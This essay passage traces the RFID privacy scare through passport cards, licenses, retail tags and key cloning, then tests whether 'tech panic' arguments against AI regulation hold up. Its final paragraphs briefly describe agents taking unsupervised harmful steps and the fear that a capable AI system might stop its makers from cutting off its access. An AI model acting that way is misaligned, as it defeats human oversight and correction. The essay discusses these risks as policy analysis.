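*EPC RFID Tag Security Weaknesses and Defenses*, by Koscher, Juels and colleagues, describes copying the readable data from a passport card and a Washington State license onto ordinary commercial tags. The researchers also read both documents from at least 50 meters away in a long hallway, and a license in a wallet close to the body from at least two meters. The protective sleeve that came with the passport card blocked reading when it was in good condition, but not always when it was crumpled. The Washington license could be read through its sleeve from tens of centimeters away. Washington had also failed to set the password for the command that disables the tag, so a stranger could probably have permanently disabled a license's tag by radio.

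The number on a passport card reveals little without the government's database, but the number never changes. Koscher and his co-authors compare it to a license plate in *FAQ on University of Washington / RSA Labs research on Passport Cards* (2009). They suggest that police could collect the numbers at a political rally and identify the people later.

The same researchers thought the risk to ordinary travelers was low. They worried more about forged cards at the border, where an officer might trust the record on the screen and look less carefully at the traveler's face. They also noted that phones transmit much farther than RFID tags, though people sometimes carry a card without a phone. Even Roberti, responding to Paget's test, accepted that a government could use such tags to track opponents, but he said this had not happened so far.

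Officials changed little and told people to use the sleeves. Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington privacy group, said this shifted the burden of protection onto citizens. The licenses are still available in a handful of states, and the Michigan Secretary of State's *Enhanced license and ID* page still includes an FAQ about the RFID chip.

### Shop goods

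In 2006 a lobbyist for the National Retail Federation told eWeek that the privacy advocates' concerns about individual shoppers were "still a fairly long way off". She was right about the timing. According to EPIC's *Radio Frequency Identification (RFID) Systems*, Walmart did not begin tagging individual items of men's clothing, including jeans, socks and underwear, until August 2010.

Clothes shops now commonly tag individual items. RAIN Alliance's *The Economic Value of RAIN Technology in Global Apparel Retail* (2026) estimates that 35 to 50 percent of clothing in developed markets, by value, carries a long-range tag, which the industry calls RAIN. The alliance is the industry's trade body, so the estimate may be generous. Macy's has tagged everything since 2017, Decathlon tags all its products, and Walmart has required tags from suppliers since 2023. The alliance's leading members shipped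 42.7 billion tag chips in 2025, about five for every person on Earth. RFID Journal's *RAIN Alliance Report Finds 2024 Tags Sales Approached 53 Billion* (2025) gives a higher figure for 2024, 52.8 billion, but that count covered five manufacturers and the 2025 count covered four.

No tracking scandal on the scale of the old warnings seems to have followed. Frith looked back over ten years and found no major RFID scandal in retail. One reason may be that shops profit from the tags by tracking stock rather than customers. The RAIN Alliance, a trade body, values tagging in clothes shops at $16 billion to $26 billion a year, all of it from knowing where the stock is, which reduces lost sales, makes better use of scarce goods and allows smaller inventories. The Alliance has reasons not to advertise customer tracking, but its estimate suggests that the tags are worthwhile without it, which would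 be odd if tracking were their main attraction.

Another reason is that shops disable most tags or tear them off at the till, partly to prevent unauthorized reading, according to RFID Journal's *RFID and Chipset Companies Aim for RAIN-based Handsets*. Bowen's original bill would have required something similar. In 2009, the European Commission recommended that companies assess the privacy risks of their RFID systems and inform people about them. Industry rules had been weak before then. Albrecht describes a company that designed tags to be hidden in the soles of shoes, against the guidelines of the standards body it belonged to. The body's president told her that the guidelines were voluntary and he could do nothing.

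This protection may not last. Some label makers now build tags into care labels or the clothing itself, where a cashier can't tear them off. Phones with built-in readers for these tags have been on sale to businesses for several quarters, and the RAIN Alliance looks forward to consumer versions that could help a retailer send a shopper promotions in real time. If those catch on, readers could be nearly everywhere, as the extreme warnings assumed.

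### Toll tags, cards and keys

Toll transponders are closer to what people feared, because they carry a fixed number, stay in the car and can be read at road speed. Since 2011 New York City has read E-ZPass tags at intersections in Midtown Manhattan to measure traffic. This is a modest use, but a new one for a device that drivers accepted as a way to pay tolls.

With payment cards, entry cards and car keys, the danger is theft or a break-in rather than tracking. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands cracked the Mifare Classic, a chip used in London's Oyster card and many office entry cards. EPIC reports that the manufacturer sued to prevent publication. Koscher and his co-authors list other teams that cloned early contactless credit cards and broke a Texas Instruments tag that is used in car keys and has a 40-bit key. Westhues copied a VeriChip, the implant that people feared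 governments would make compulsory. Such a copy could have opened a door that relied on the chip for access.

The campaigners knew about cloning, as Westhues's break-in at the California Capitol shows, but they mostly used it to argue about surveillance and said less about weak locks. Garland (2026), in *4 RFID Security Myths You Need To Stop Believing*, considers skimming of contactless bank cards still a real threat at payment terminals but much less practical for criminals elsewhere. Fraud records that separated skimmed cards from stolen ones would be better evidence than a judgment about what is practical. These crimes are easier to count than secret tracking because people know when their car has been stolen or their account emptied.

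### Three explanations

Interest in RFID fell before most of the tags existed. Frith notes that Google searches for it peaked around 2007, when shops were still in the early stages of using tags, and that the tagging people had once boycotted later spread with little public attention. This timing adds to the doubt about whether people calmed down because they grew familiar with the technology, as described in ITIF's cycle.

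The danger may always have been small. The passport card is a rough test, because it was issued without the cryptography that protesters had won for the e-passport. If that cryptography was what kept travelers safe, we might expect some victims among people who carried the unprotected cards, but none are known. I put only moderate weight on this, because the cards were rare (four states had issued roughly 192,000 enhanced licenses by mid-2009) and anyone whose card was skimmed would probably never have found out.

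Protest is the best explanation for the e-passport's design. Frith thinks the protests may also have slowed tagging in retail and scared companies into better privacy practices, and he notes that the industry's main trade publication added a regular privacy column. Legislation is a less likely reason the alarm faded. California and Washington passed their skimming bans in 2008, after searches had peaked, and neither law did much about shop goods.

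The remaining explanation is that people got used to being tracked. Frith suggests that RFID data came to seem "quaint" beside the profiles that companies build from phones, browsing and card purchases. In 2009 a spokeswoman for Washington's licensing department told the Associated Press that it was much easier to track someone through a cell phone. But most Americans didn't own a smartphone in 2007, so this better explains why the alarm never came back than why it began to fade. Also, a company that can buy phone location data has little reason to install RFID readers in every doorway, whether or not its customers have stopped caring about being tracked.

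Journalists and campaigners may also have moved on simply because the predicted supermarkets full of tagged goods didn't appear. Frith says the tags were still expensive and often didn't work as well as the industry had hoped.

My best guess is that the alarm faded for different reasons in different uses. Protest made the e-passport safer. Shop tags were delayed and dropped out of the news, and by the time they arrived, phones had made people less likely to notice them. This doesn't settle how dangerous the tags would have been if nobody had objected.

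Better evidence could separate these explanations. An audit of the reader logs at shops that leave tags working would show whether the shops recognize returning customers. If they could easily do so but don't, the danger was probably small. Company records from 2003 to 2010 would show whether managers chose to disable tags because of the protests or for some other reason, and a comparison with countries that had no protests would help too. Surveys with the same questions about tags from before and after smartphones spread, with separate results for people who don't own one, would test whether people got used to tracking.

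Consumer phones that read clothing tags may provide a more natural test of why the alarm faded. If shoppers find out that a stranger's phone can read the tag in their coat and don't mind, they have probably got used to tracking. If they start another boycott, the alarm may have faded because they didn't know the tags were there.

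## Whether the RFID episode says anything about AI

Writers who call the fear of AI a panic usually argue from a general pattern of past scares, and few mention RFID. Ryan Hagemann did in *Time to stop panicking about artificial intelligence* (2017), written for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. He applied Castro and McQuinn's privacy panic cycle to AI and credited Thierer with placing it in the "rising panic" stage. He expected the fear to get worse and then "inevitably pass", and he advised legislators to avoid apocalyptic language and technology-specific rules. He wrote that once AI was part of daily life, people would wonder how they had ever done without it, as they had with "the camera, RFID chips and the smartphone".

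Hagemann takes the comparison no further, and RFID is the weakest of his three examples. People may well have learned to love their phones, but they can't have learned to love a technology they don't know they are using. Frith opens his history of RFID by telling readers they can be forgiven for never having heard of it.

Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, made a much fuller case for permissionless innovation in AI without mentioning RFID. Their precedents are the printing press, factory automation and the internet of the 1990s. They cite a 1963 *Life* magazine cover that described automation as a "point of no return for everybody", and they credit light regulation for America's lead over Europe in internet companies.

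In May 2023, five months after the chatbot ChatGPT was released, ITIF's Center for Data Innovation revived the cycle under a new name, the "Tech Panic Cycle". In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro placed generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request, in the "rising panic" stage. The 2015 version had included RFID as a case study, but the 2023 paper left out RFID and used printed books, recorded sound and films. Grady and Castro wanted lawmakers to pass no laws aimed at generative AI until the cycle reached its last stage.

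Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) reprinted that cycle in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a primer for the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank. They don't mention RFID either. State legislators had introduced nearly 600 AI bills by April 2024, by their count, compared with the fifty or so on RFID in 2006.

Thierer (2024) made the case to Congress that June in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*. He asked for a "learning period moratorium" that would block new AI agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes and override burdensome state and local rules. In his main statement, he bases his argument on competition with China and a warning against "worst-case thinking", and doesn't mention RFID. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

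Governor Schwarzenegger had vetoed California's RFID bill for a similar reason, that state rules might contradict federal ones. But he was waiting for a federal standard that was already on its way, whereas Thierer wanted Congress to hold back both state rules and most new federal ones.

The dispute over state laws has continued. An essay in The Fulcrum complains that legislatures, steered by emotion, "rushed forward" with bans on AI therapy tools and limits on AI companions. In *Law Proofing the Future* (January 2026), Dickinson described a recurring sequence of wonder, fear and legislation. He would leave AI mostly to the general law of fraud, injury and contract. In his introduction he names novels, comic books, film, radio, cable and video games as earlier panics, but not RFID.

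The RFID scare's connection to AI is mostly indirect. Castro and McQuinn drew on the scare to build their model, which others now apply to AI without referring to RFID.

### The argument at its strongest

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case runs roughly like this:

1. Alarm is a weak sign of harm, because people raise it about nearly every important new technology, including many that turn out well.
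2. Early laws rest on guesses about what a technology will do, and a wrong guess can block something useful.
3. Courts, companies and narrow new rules can correct harms as they appear.
4. Lawmakers should therefore wait for actual harm before passing laws aimed at AI.

The comparison with RFID doesn't depend on AI being harmless. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say that calling the reaction a technopanic doesn't mean the technology is safe, and Grady and Castro accept that some past concerns were legitimate.

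The RFID episode supports the premise about guesses fairly well. Four states banned forced implants, which hardly anyone was proposing, while shops tagged billions of goods under almost no new rules. Dickinson gives a more recent example of an early law with a bad side effect. After Mississippi required social networks to verify their users' ages, Bluesky, a small competitor to the big platforms, stopped operating in the state.

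Driverless cars provide better evidence than RFID that familiarity calms people. City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026) reports that support for driverless cars surged in San Francisco as more people used them. RFID provides no such evidence because interest in it fell before most of the tags existed.

However, if regulators can't foresee what AI will do, neither can the people who tell them not to worry. In 2017 Thierer and colleagues expected most AI of the next few decades to remain "weak and highly specialized". They pointed out that trading software couldn't plan a drive through rush-hour traffic or suggest three Chinese restaurants nearby. Five years later, millions of people had a chatbot that would attempt all of these tasks.

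If people panic equally about harmless and harmful technologies, their panic about AI is no reason to think it is either dangerous or safe. An estimate of the danger would have to come from evidence about AI itself.

Under Grady and Castro's rule about when to legislate, lawmakers would also never act if people stayed afraid because the harm was real. The rule has them wait for the last stage of the cycle, which begins when the public has stopped being afraid. Grady and Castro do say that any necessary laws should target actual harms, but they don't explain how a lawmaker in the middle of the cycle could tell a justified fear from a passing one.

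### How the past scares were chosen

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, likens the fear of AI to earlier scares, "all of which have proven to be wrong". Its examples include predictions of famine in the 1960s and of unsustainable population growth in the 1970s. Because the list includes only false alarms, it can't show how often such warnings turn out to be right.

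Grady and Castro had a better reason for their choice. Books, records and films resemble generative AI in that each has many uses, offers a new kind of content and makes content much cheaper. But these similarities concern the technologies' benefits, so they are little help in judging whether the dangers are similar. In a fairer test, a researcher would list every technology that drew organized protest in a given decade, without knowing how each case ended, and then count how many did serious harm.

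Some warnings did come true. Henwood cites the hacking of a Jeep in 2015, which followed years of security research and unheeded warnings. Like the copying of the door card in the California Capitol, the hack was a demonstration, so it proved the danger but harmed no one. Cars in general are a stronger example, because comparing a car with a horse missed the effects of mass adoption. The RSNA Daily Bulletin, a conference newspaper for radiologists, reports a 2025 talk in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that replacing one horse with one car changes little, but replacing 100,000 changes how a whole system works, "and that is where the nightmares begin".

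Even the paper by Thierer and colleagues includes a warning that proved correct. Johannes Trithemius, a fifteenth-century monk, feared that the printing press would destroy the scribes' way of life, and Thierer and colleagues concede that pessimists like him were right about that. They reply that printing created far more work than it destroyed. This is a good reason to welcome the press, but the example also shows that a warning can be listed as a false alarm even though it was right about the people it concerned.

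The cases that ended well don't show that waiting was wise, either. According to Grady and Castro, the American musicians' union banned its members from making records in 1942 and wound the ban down in return for royalties. Grady and Castro also think that age ratings for films still have merit. They grant that society and markets "often adapted to mitigate risks". Some of this adaptation happened because people were alarmed, as with the e-passport.

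### When the possible loss is large

An unlikely harm can be worth preventing if it is big enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a restriction would cost society $1 billion in delayed benefits and would prevent a harm that otherwise has a 1 percent chance of happening. If the harm would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $100 million, and lawmakers should leave the technology alone. If the harm would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion, ten times the cost of the restriction, and they should restrict it. Yet 99 times out of 100, the harm would not have happened anyway, and the restriction would look in hindsight like the product of a panic.

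If people would notice the trillion-dollar harm and stop it after 1 percent of the damage, the expected loss falls back to $100 million, and waiting becomes the better choice. So when the possible loss is very large, the case for waiting depends almost entirely on whether people can correct harms as they appear.

Thierer and colleagues make an exception in a footnote, where they accept that regulation may be warranted when a threat is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". If a threat must meet all five conditions, the exception doesn't cover the trillion-dollar example, because a 1 percent chance isn't highly probable. It would then leave out the cases that people who worry about AI catastrophe have in mind.

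The historical record is also a poor guide to the worst outcomes, because no one would be left to record a scare that ended in human extinction. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that human life would end within the century unless the world united under a single government. The world didn't unite, and humanity survived. Russell was too confident, but our survival doesn't show that the danger was small. Governments also restricted who could build nuclear bombs instead of waiting to deal with the harms afterward.

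Thierer's best reply is that restrictions can do great harm too. His 2017 paper cites a Mercatus projection that slowing the arrival of driverless cars by 5 percent would lead to 15,500 additional deaths over 31 years. The 2024 primer adds that fear of nuclear weapons spread to nuclear power and held back a source of cheap energy for decades. It also criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested in a 2019 talk that preventing catastrophe might require constant surveillance of everyone, perhaps through a necklace with cameras. A world government with that power could itself be a catastrophe, and might be as hard to undo as the one it was meant to prevent.

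This is a strong argument against camera necklaces. It is much weaker against milder measures, such as requiring companies to test their models before release or to report accidents, because those put far less at risk.

### RFID and AI compared

An RFID tag does one fairly simple thing. Thierer told Congress that AI could revolutionize "every segment of the economy". If he is right about the benefits, AI can also go wrong in every segment. He and his co-authors argued in 2017 that rules written for medical AI shouldn't accidentally cover harmless social media features. That is sensible, but AI's variety of uses also makes any single precedent a poor guide. Even RFID's risks differed so much between passports, coats and car keys that no single judgment applied to all of them.

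RFID and AI are more alike in how easily they can be withdrawn than they first appear. A cashier can tear off a tag, and a government can redesign a passport, though the old ones stay in circulation until they expire. A chatbot that runs on a company's own computers is in some ways easier to withdraw. Italy banned ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and the service returned about a month later. But once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. Two US senators wrote to Meta about this kind of release in June 2023, warning of fraud and malware.

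The people raising the alarm are also different. The campaign against RFID came mostly from outside the industry, but Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list among those alarmed about AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. They explain the company heads' warnings largely as marketing, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. This may be true of some chief executives, but it is a poor explanation for the warnings of Bengio, a university professor. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also admit that this backlash is "unprecedented", and observe that Mark Zuckerberg never warned that Facebook might wipe out humanity. That counts against Grady and Castro's claim to policymakers that "this time is not different".

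The pioneers could be wrong despite their expertise, and some of the alarm was weaker than the headlines suggested. The primer cites interviews with early signers of a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Most of those interviewed didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described, and one admitted to not having read all of it.

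The clearest difference is in recorded harm. Roberti could fairly ask for the name of one person whose privacy RFID had violated, but victims of AI are easier to find. Swindlers have used AI to imitate the voices and faces of people their victims trust, and others have used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Thierer and colleagues themselves describe an earlier case. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard reported in 2013 that searches for typically African-American names brought up advertisements hinting at a criminal record, even for people who had none.

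Because of these harms, fears about AI can no longer all be dismissed as imaginary, but the harms don't settle what lawmakers should do. Fraud was a crime long before anyone could fake a voice, and Dickinson, who writes that "fraud is still fraud", could cite this as a reason to rely on existing law.

The standard of proof also matters. Mani Basharzad, writing for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, says that "we should do nothing about AI" until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm. A wave of faked voices and images might not meet that standard, however bad it was for the victims.

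Grady and Castro's response to one early report shows the risk of judging a new fear by its resemblance to old ones. In 2023 they dismissed a Brussels newspaper's story about a man who killed himself after talking to a chatbot, because newspapers had once blamed suicides on novels. They were right that the story didn't prove the chatbot caused his death, but the old headlines about novels don't help to answer whether it did. The conversation might help, and chatbots usually leave a record of what was said, whereas skimming an RFID tag usually leaves no record.

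### Which fears the precedent fits

RFID is most useful as a guide to fears about AI surveillance. With both technologies, someone has to collect the data, keep it, link it to names and have a reason to use it. RFID's history suggests checking each of these steps before assuming that a company will do whatever the technology allows. It also supports Brito's old distinction between shops and governments. Thierer and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they accept that software for policing and criminal sentencing may need more public oversight than commercial AI.

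The RFID episode is an imperfect precedent for AI. The worst RFID predictions depended on somebody combining enormous numbers of readings, which was a lot of work for little reward, and AI is good at this work. Thierer and his co-authors write that a machine can quickly process more information than a person could absorb in a lifetime. Location records that were once harmless because nobody had time to go through them may not stay harmless.

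The RFID precedent partly fits fears about AI and crime. Thieves can copy an RFID key card or use an AI model to break into a network, and in both cases the victims often find out and can report the crime. This makes it more reasonable to deal with the harm as it appears, as long as the damage is limited.

The fear of losing control of AI systems has no counterpart in the RFID scare, because a passive tag does nothing until a reader prompts it. In 2023 Grady and Castro denied that "A.I. agents" themselves would produce disinformation. Since then, companies have released AI agents that browse websites and carry out tasks with little supervision. Such an agent can take a harmful step that no person chose, though a single such mistake is far less serious than a catastrophe.

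As long as a company can cut off an agent's access, it can deal with such mistakes as they appear, which is roughly what Thierer recommends. People who fear losing control of AI think a more capable system might prevent its makers from cutting off its access, and then the harm would appear only when it was too late to correct. The history of RFID offers no evidence about whether such a system is likely.
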